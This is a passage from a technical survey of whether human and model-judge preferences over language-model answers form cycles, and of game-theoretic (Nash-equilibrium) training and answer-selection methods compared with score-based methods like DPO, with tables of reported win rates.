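*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example with four answers. The first beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51%, and the third beats the first 54%. The fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51%, so it is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium always picks it. In general, if no two answers tie, they fall into tiers. Every answer in a higher tier beats every answer in a lower one, and each tier is either a single answer or a cycle. The equilibrium uses only the top tier, so cycles in lower tiers don't affect it. If there is no Condorcet winner,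 the top tier is a cycle. With only three answers, there is a cycle exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

### How noise imitates cycles

If three items are exactly evenly matched and each pair is compared once, the eight possible sets of results are equally likely, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. A quarter of such triples therefore look cyclic even though people have no preference among the items. Ten evenly matched items form 120 triples, of which 30 look cyclic on average.

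Noise can also make a real order look like a cycle. Suppose X beats Y 55% of the time, Y beats Z 55% of the time and X beats Z 60% of the time. With one duel per pair, the results form a cycle 24% of the time. With 101 duels per pair, the majority results still form a cycle about 4% of the time.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows this effect in Werewolf, a hidden-role game, played by eight language models. The full set of 31,472 games contains no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contain about two on average. These are game results, not human preferences, but a modest number of votes can produce false cycles in the same way.

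Most tests assume that preferences are transitive unless the data show otherwise, so a small data set usually passes, and a failure to detect cycles is not evidence that there are none. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that transitivity fails, and rejects this only if the results for every triple contradict it. If the higher-ranked item wins 60% of the observed duels in every pair, the test needs about 105 duels per pair to rule out a cycle at the 5% level. At 55%, it needs about 420. The current version requires the same number of duels for every pair, which Arena's votes don't provide.

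### Search rankings

Some of the best evidence on how often a Condorcet winner is missing comes from search, although the users were simulated. Dudík and colleagues drew random subsets of 136 ranking methods from MSLR, a Microsoft data set for research on search engines, and simulated the clicks of someone looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. They adapted the experiment from an earlier one by Zoghi and colleagues, which simulated an idealised user who examines every result. That experiment also regularly produced cases without a winner.

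However, the equilibria were small. Among more than a million preference matrices, the vast majority had equilibria that used one or three ranking methods, fewer than 0.03% had one that used five, and none had one that used more. By contrast, in ten-item games where coin tosses decide each comparison, about 75% of equilibria use five or more items. The simulated preferences had enough common order that only a few methods ranked near the top. In over 99.9% of cases, the equilibrium included at least one Copeland winner, a method that beats the largest number of others.

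### Votes between language models

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for cyclic patterns in 57,477 Arena votes. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, leaving 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then converted each pair's win rate to log-odds and gave each model a score, choosing the scores so that their differences matched the log-odds as closely as possible. The cyclic part is what the score differences leave unexplained, and it made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. In data simulated from fitted scores, noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008).

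*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. A cyclic share of 4.2% therefore doesn't mean that 4.2% of triples are cycles. Win rates of 60% for X over Y, 60% for Y over Z and 55% for X over Z give a consistent order but a cyclic share of 34%. The share is 83% in the A–B–C game, where the win rates around the circle are 70%, 60% and 80%. The Arena figure of 4.2% is far below both, and noise could account for more than half of it. Xing also cautions that combining votes across people and prompts can produce cyclic patterns.

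*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a larger dataset of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. It found that scores fail mainly by underestimating how one-sided votes are between closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. One possible reason is that similar models differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details.

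Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying the difference between two models' scores by a factor that depends on how closely the models are related. A factor of 1 means votes between the two models are as one-sided as votes between unrelated models with the same score difference.

| Treatment of ties | Versions of one model | Sizes within one generation | Other models from one lab |
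|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Modelled as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Counted as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Multiplying a score difference by a positive factor can't reverse its sign, so this departure from Bradley–Terry creates no cycles. Models that can represent cycles barely improved predictions of held-out votes.

For a given set of pairs, choosing between dropping ties and counting them as half a win can't create or remove a cycle, because the item with more wins than losses leads under both rules. But the choice changes the margins, so it can change the equilibrium weights. Counting ties as half a win shrinks the margin most for pairs that tie often. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

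*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) finds that when Arena model i beats j and j beats k, the Bradley–Terry ranking keeps the three in that order 77.29% of the time. The other 23% is not a cycle rate, because results against other models can lead the ranking to reverse a narrow win even when the three models have a consistent order. The count also includes each cycle three times, once from each starting point, and a ranking can preserve at most one of those three orders.

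All these figures compare models, not individual answers, and are averaged over many prompts. Arena usually collects only one vote on each pair of answers, so its data can't show whether people's preferences among the answers to one prompt form a cycle. A data set that selects for cycles can't show how often they occur naturally. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, built its cyclic test sets by searching for answers whose ratings on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness could be linked into a cycle.

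### Inconsistent people and pooled disagreement

When every voter in an election submits a ranking, each voter's preferences are consistent, so any cycle in the majority preferences comes from disagreement between voters. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) converted rankings from elections and a joke-rating data set into pairwise comparisons. It describes large amounts of intransitivity as rare in practice.

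Combining criteria can produce cycles, just as combining people's preferences can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length. For every set of three measures, it treated each measure as a voter on every pair of models and counted near-ties as abstentions. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A subject counted if any of the 20 combinations of measures produced a cycle, so this figure is not the share of triples that are cyclic.

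The easiest way to measure individual inconsistency is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own questions. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. In all 75 repeated comparisons, the participant had preferred one answer the first time, whereas 148 of the 821 judgments in the main data set were ties.

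A 68% agreement rate is what we would see if each person independently picked their favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose someone like this has a consistent order for three answers and judges each pair once. The results form a circle with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

So 16% of the person's triples would look cyclic, despite a consistent underlying order.

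Random inconsistency of this kind needn't affect the equilibrium. If everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time in every pair, each margin shrinks to 60% of what it would be if everyone always did. Multiplying the whole preference matrix by 0.6 leaves its equilibrium unchanged, although the learner needs more duels to find it.

Real inconsistency may not be so harmless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two sets of human judgments used in alignment research and found that inconsistency systematically biased the results. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings rather than pairwise choices, but a similar bias in comparisons could reverse a majority and so create or remove a cycle.

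### Cycles in model judges

Model judges can compare answers to the same prompt at scale. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among the answers were non-transitive. The judges gave probabilities instead of simple verdicts, so exact ties were unlikely. Xu and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of presentation.

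| Models being compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between first, second and third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear leader, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were almost as cyclic as random choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the answers apart and relied mostly on biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences had fewer cycles, which were most common when the models were of similar quality. After averaging over all instructions, its preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, so a model-level leaderboard can look perfectly ordered even when the judge's preferences are cyclic on individual instructions.

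*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) reports that cycles in model preferences often have more structure than noise would produce. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. Every question forced a choice, so there were no ties, and each pair appeared in both orders under four wordings.

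Chawla and colleagues tested a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If i beats j and j beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as the winner won in each of those comparisons. In nearly all cases, violations exceeded what one noisy ordering could explain, and they persisted even with wording and presentation order fixed. A mixture, in which each choice follows one of several consistent orderings picked at random, often predicted the choices better. Under such a mixture, a single model can produce Condorcet's paradox.

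The effective number of orderings ranged from one to almost five, and one was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Human answers to the car dilemmas required about 2.6. A mixture of orderings does not necessarily represent different values. OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations required almost five, but that is a factual question, so the extra orderings probably describe patterns of error.

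### What probability models predict

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* calculates how often pooling the preferences of people with consistent rankings produces a cycle. Three answers have six possible rankings. If we draw the share of people with each ranking uniformly at random, about 6% of populations have a cycle. If three people each rank the answers at random, the rate is 12 out of 216, or 5.6%. Both rates are far below the 25% for coin flips because each person's ranking is consistent.

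With a fixed panel of at least three people who rank the answers at random, however, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the list of answers grows. A cycle alone doesn't determine the equilibrium, since it may be below the top tier. The probability of a Condorcet winner also tends to zero, though much more slowly, and this result matters more for the equilibrium.

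A rough calculation for three people and n answers shows why. A Condorcet winner can't have any other answer above it on two of the three lists. If a answers are above it on one list and b on another, about ab/n answers are above it on both, so ab can't be much larger than n. The most likely way to satisfy this for every pair of lists is for the answer to be in roughly the top √n on all three. This has probability (1/√n)³. Since any of the n answers could be the winner, the total probability is about

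n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the probability is 10% for 100 answers and 1% for 10,000. For larger odd panels the rate gets closer to 1/n, and for even panels it is 1/n.

The same rates hold in the *Luce model*, which allows some answers to be better than others. Each person builds a ranking from the top down, repeatedly choosing from the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The chance that a person ranks i above j is then i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A very large population would therefore have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem are a kind of sampling noise caused by using a small panel.

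The theorem also limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the rest. It gives developers reason to be cautious if they collect many answers from a few raters and treat the raters' majorities as the target, but it isn't evidence that the wider population lacks a favourite answer.

### Whether scores fit well enough

Sceptics of the game view have good evidence. In Xing's Arena data, the estimated loss from using scores was about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise, roughly the loss from a two-percentage-point error in the win rate of an evenly matched pair. Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting the odds between related models barely changed the leaderboard.

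Scores also work well for predicting preferences between answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models using only the Bradley–Terry objective and 26 million carefully selected comparisons. Their best model outperformed every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks. In an earlier family of models, changing the loss function brought no consistent gains. A developer with a limited budget may well gain more from better data than from a model that can represent cycles.

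Cycles are hard to detect from average accuracy because they barely change it. Scores can match two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle. Even if 8.5% of triples were cyclic, the highest rate for GPT-4-Turbo, scores would get only about 2.8% of majorities wrong. If those majorities were all 55–45 splits, accuracy on individual judgments would fall by just 0.3 percentage points, which is far smaller than people's own inconsistency.

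Training also samples comparisons unevenly, because it pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers. These are likely to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common among close contenders. Scores can also miss a Condorcet winner when there is no cycle, as in the earlier example of the three colours. But choosing wrongly between close contenders usually matters little. In a cycle where each answer beats the next 52% of the time, a model that always gives one of these answers loses to the best reply by only 52 to 48.

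The Arena results make large cycles between whole models unlikely, but they don't show how often people's preferences among the best answers to a single prompt lack a winner. Measuring that would require many people to judge the same answers. Five answers form ten pairs, so even if people split 60–40 on every pair, Toyoda's test would need about 1,050 judgments per prompt to rule out a cycle.

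## Experiments in simulated games and language-model training

Computing a strategy's duality gap requires finding the best reply to it, which requires the whole preference matrix. In simulated games, researchers have this matrix because they choose it. Nobody has the full matrix for a language model's possible answers, so training experiments report win rates against a few other models instead.

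### Games with known payoffs

Hait and colleagues tested PMO-LB, their log-barrier algorithm, on two simulated security games in which a patrol defends targets on a 7-by-7 grid. The games' payoff tables are 61 × 21 and 39 × 35. They ran PMO-LB and five competitors for 10 million rounds each and averaged ten runs per game. PMO-LB had the smallest gap in both games.

If the gap shrinks as t^(−κ), its graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −κ. The predicted slope is −1/2 for PMO-LB and −1/4 for the simplest competitor, which mixes in uniform exploration. Between round 10,000 and round 10 million, these rates would shrink the gap by a factor of about 32 for PMO-LB and only 5.6 for the competitor. Hait and colleagues fitted the slopes from round 10,000 onwards, and for most of the algorithms the fitted slope agreed with the prediction.

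Four of the five competitors don't observe the opponent's choices, so PMO-LB may beat them because it has more information. Uniform exploration is the fairer comparison because it also observes both choices. The tuning probably mattered too. With the theorem's constants, γ would still be about 5 or more at the end of these runs and both players would choose almost uniformly, so the version that won almost certainly used a much weaker log-barrier.

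These aren't preference games, because a matrix with different numbers of rows and columns can't be skew-symmetric. Chen and colleagues did use skew-symmetric matrices, with 10 items when the policy was stored as a table and 100 when it was a neural network. They usually chose a few random strategies and built the matrix so that each strategy tied with every item. This guarantees their theorem's condition that some equilibrium uses every item.

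With 10 items, optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly, consistent with the theorem. Penalised methods levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty. Three methods that solve an inner optimisation problem at each update (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) did not converge, even after an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that ten inner steps were too few, but these methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others.

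Tiapkin and colleagues simulated preferences that vary with a random context and trained a neural network to respond to that context. Over 25 random seeds, their method, Nash Prox, came closest to the penalised equilibrium. EGPO, which uses a one-step lookahead, was unstable in this test. Zhou and colleagues, who developed EGPO, found that it was among the fastest methods when payoffs were exact, and that its lead was largest when the penalty was weakest.

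Each of the four papers finds that its own method does best in a different kind of game. These results are good evidence that the convergence theorems describe real behaviour, but they don't show which method to use on a language model.

### A language model with a favourite colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the choice of target directly by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons between red, green and blue. They trained one copy of the model with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), using win rates from the data as payoffs. They trained another copy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to score highly on a reward model fitted to the same data.

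The first population was the earlier group of five, in which red is the Borda winner but a majority ranks blue first. The reward-trained model almost always answered red, and the self-play model almost always answered blue. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green from the options, the reward-trained model switched to blue. The two models differed because they were trained toward different targets, since better training on the fitted scores would only make the reward-trained model choose red more reliably when green is an option.

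The second population's preferences formed the symmetric three-way cycle of Condorcet's paradox. The self-play model answered with each colour about a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, while the reward-trained model always answered green.

This result is harder to interpret because the two copies had different training settings. Only the self-play copy had a bonus for varied answers, and 10% of each of its batches were colours drawn uniformly at random. It also trained for 30 epochs, while the reward-trained copy trained for 4. A bonus for variety favours an even split whether or not there is a game. The three colours have almost equal scores in this population, so the same bonus could have made the reward-trained copy spread its answers too.

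A cycle with unequal margins would distinguish between the two explanations. In the A–B–C game, a variety bonus pulls towards equal thirds, while the equilibrium gives A 1/6, B 1/2 and C 1/3. Both copies would need the same bonus. The three populations in the colour experiment don't include such a cycle.

### Benchmark scores since 2024

The first large-scale results used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, normally GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

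In 2024, SPPO, a relative of SPO, used a small preference model called PairRM to compare a model's own answers. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it reached 28.5% with Mistral 7B and 38.8% with Llama 3 8B, and outperformed two methods that train directly on comparisons without self-play. INPO, which fits each new policy to single comparisons, reached 42.6%, also in 2024. It started from a version of Llama 3 8B trained on example answers, and an open-weight preference model judged the pairs.

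These scores look less impressive beside the 44.7% that SimPO, a score-based method without a game, reached with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) cite both the INPO and SimPO figures in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Because the starting models differ, the comparison doesn't show whether seeking an equilibrium works better or worse than SimPO.

*S-SPPO* (June 2026) raised the figure for this family of methods to 47.5%. It traces a failure of SPPO to judges that confidently pick a winner between two answers with the same meaning, which makes the model learn from noise. The remedy lowers the judges' confidence in such cases and keeps the model's internal representations of different answers apart. The game's structure and target stay the same, so the improvement comes from a better training signal.

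### Direct Nash Optimization taken apart

Tsai and colleagues provide the most detailed ablations. They re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method, and ran it for three iterations. In each iteration, the model wrote five answers per prompt. GPT-4o rated these answers and a "gold" answer of its own from 0 to 6. The model then learned from pairs with clearly different ratings, using DPO (direct preference optimisation), a loss that assumes Bradley–Terry preferences but needs no separate reward model.

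| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| Imitating top-rated answers from a fixed data set | 33.7% |
| DPO on a fixed data set | 37.0% |
| DNO, three iterations | 45.3% |

The same procedure raised Mistral 7B Instruct's score from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o was both the opponent and the judge. The ordinary win rates have standard errors of at most 1.9 points, but each configuration was trained only once. Another run of the full procedure on Llama, in a slightly different configuration, scored 43.9%. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older opponent by 5 to 10 points, so tuning alone could produce a difference as large as the 8-point lead over DPO.

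The practical version of DNO isn't a good test of the equilibrium because it builds its pairs from numerical ratings, and the ratings of one set of answers can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues themselves describe the procedure as an iterative form of DPO that differs in how it chooses pairs.

Their ablations on Llama suggest where the gain came from:

- Scores fell by 6 to 10 points when they removed the gold answers, stopped reusing pairs from earlier iterations, or accepted only pairs that the gold answer won.
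- Scores stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend, as the number of sampled answers per prompt went from one to seven. More candidates therefore don't explain the gain.
- With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater instead of GPT-4o, the model kept 62% of its gain. For Mistral 7B, rated by Mistral Large, the figure was 82%.

GPT-4o may be a better rater, or it may give higher ratings to models that learned from it. Tsai and colleagues cite research that found a strong bias of this kind when the same model generates the training data and judges the results. Length may also be a factor, since the average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, and length control is only a statistical adjustment.

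Tsai and colleagues say they did not train Llama to imitate GPT-4o's gold answers directly, a control that would show how much of the gain comes from imitation alone. They did try two other methods that use fresh answers, SPPO and Online DPO, but both ended below the starting model. They draw no conclusions from those runs because they tuned little beyond the learning rate.

Training on fresh answers from the current model probably helps by itself. Tsai and colleagues cite one study that attributes the advantage of online training mainly to this sampling. In another, refreshing the answers every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them continuously, and much better than using a fixed data set. A game-based method that uses fresh answers should therefore beat DPO on a fixed data set, even if seeking an equilibrium adds nothing.

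### Comparisons with a shared judge

Zhou and colleagues compared six game-based methods using the same judge and number of training epochs. The starting model was Gemma 2 2B after training on example answers. The judge, another copy of Gemma 2 2B trained on public preference data, made the comparisons used for both training and final evaluation. The table gives the range for each method's two best checkpoints, which Zhou and colleagues chose by win rate against the starting model.

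| Method | Win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against this method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online mirror descent (close to INPO) | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Online IPO, another version | 66.3–66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The results have no error bars, so EGPO's narrow lead over MPO could be noise. MPO came second even though it was one of the methods that failed to converge in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, which shows how poorly simulations predict these rankings.

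Implementation had a larger effect than most differences between algorithms. The two versions of Nash-MD scored almost 18 points apart against the starting model. The policy-gradient version came from a public software library, and Zhou and colleagues wrote the other using their own formulation of the loss.

EGPO's lead can't come from a better judge, because all the methods use the same one. But every method in the table is designed to find an equilibrium, so the experiment can't show whether training toward an equilibrium works better than maximizing a score. It also measures success by the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

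The judge's preferences put all seven models in one consistent order, with EGPO first, MPO second and Nash-MD third. Zhou and colleagues call these preferences non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD head to head but does slightly worse against the starting model than Nash-MD does. Both methods beat the starting model, however, so there is no cycle. If the difference is more than noise, it contradicts Bradley–Terry, but EGPO is still a Condorcet winner among these models. The judge could still have cyclic preferences on individual prompts.

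Tiapkin and colleagues came closer to testing the target itself. They also started from a model trained on example answers, Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 2 2B served as the judge during training, and the much larger Gemma 3 27B judged the final answers. They compared Nash Prox with Online IPO, which is designed to reach the same penalised equilibrium, and with Online DPO, which assumes that preferences come from scores. All three methods learn from fresh answers.

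| Comparison | Win rate of the first method, with 99.9% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Nash Prox against the starting model | 94.3% ± 1.0 |
| Nash Prox against Online DPO | 53.4% ± 1.7 |
| Nash Prox against Online IPO | 56.3% ± 1.7 |
| Online DPO against Online IPO | 52.8% ± 1.7 |

Most of the improvement over the starting model doesn't depend on aiming for the equilibrium, since Online DPO also beat that model 93.3% of the time. Online IPO aims for the equilibrium but still lost to a score-based method. Nash Prox differs from Online IPO mainly in its second penalty, which keeps the model near a running average of its past parameters, so its lead probably comes from more stable training. In the simulated game, however, Online DPO diverged, as expected when scores can't represent the preferences.

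Adding the same running-average penalty to Online DPO would test this explanation. Any remaining advantage for Nash Prox would then come from its target. The published comparison doesn't include such a model. It also omits Nash-MD and EGPO, because Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

A second control would change the judge. If the judge's preferences come exactly from scores, the highest-scoring answer is a Condorcet winner, so without a penalty both targets select it. If a game-based method still wins by the same amount with this judge, its advantage must come from the optimisation. If the advantage appears only with a judge known to have cycles among its top answers, it comes from targeting the equilibrium. Each method would need the same starting model, number of comparisons and tuning budget, and several training runs. The colour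 experiment varies the preferences in this way, but its two methods had different settings. None of the larger experiments above varies the preferences.

### Selecting answers without training

Another way to avoid differences in training is to keep the model fixed. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw 64 answers from a fixed model and use a preference model to compare all 2,016 pairs. They then compute the equilibrium of the game defined by these comparisons and draw the final answer from it.

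The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and compared the results with reference answers on three data sets. A separate model judged each pair in both orders.

| Data set | One ordinary answer | Equilibrium of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

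Each row uses only 100 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate could be as high as 5 percentage points. On TLDR, the method did about as well as a version of the model trained with DPO. Replacing the preference model with one a twentieth of the size made little difference there, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on a large preference model.

The gains show that choosing among 64 answers is much better than taking the first one. The headline results don't compare the equilibrium choice with the answer that has the highest average win rate among the same 64, so they don't show how much the equilibrium contributes. If one answer clearly beats all the others, both methods will usually pick it.

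### Why win rates don't measure the duality gap

A benchmark with a single opponent can rank an equilibrium below a much more exploitable strategy. In the A–B–C game, if the benchmark's opponent always plays A, always playing C wins 80% of the time and the equilibrium wins 50%. But C loses to B 60% of the time, while no strategy beats the equilibrium more than half the time. Training toward an equilibrium therefore differs from training for a high score against GPT-4 Turbo.

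Testing more opponents gives a lower bound on the gap. EGPO beats the starting model 77.4% of the time, a margin of 0.548, so the starting model's gap in the judge's game is at least twice that, or 1.10. Nash-MD loses to one EGPO checkpoint 56.0% of the time, so that version of Nash-MD has a gap of at least 0.24. For EGPO, which beat every other method, the table gives only the trivial lower bound of zero, and an untested model might still beat it easily.

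Win rates also leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A method can score better just by moving further from that model, even if it ends up further from the penalised equilibrium that the theorem describes.

Upper bounds are much harder to get, even for answer selection. Hosseini and colleagues prove one, but it requires at least 4 log(2/ε)/q samples, where ε is the preference model's typical error in a win probability and q is the probability of the least likely possible answer. With 64 samples and an error of 0.1, the theorem applies only if every possible answer has a probability of at least 19%, and a language model has far too many possible answers to meet that condition.

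A more practical test would freeze the finished model and train a new opponent to beat it, using the same judge. If the opponent won 60% of the time, the frozen model's gap would be at least 0.4. Failing to find a strong opponent wouldn't prove that none exists, but it would be better evidence of that than wins over models that never trained against the finished one. None of the opponents in the win-rate tables above were trained this way.
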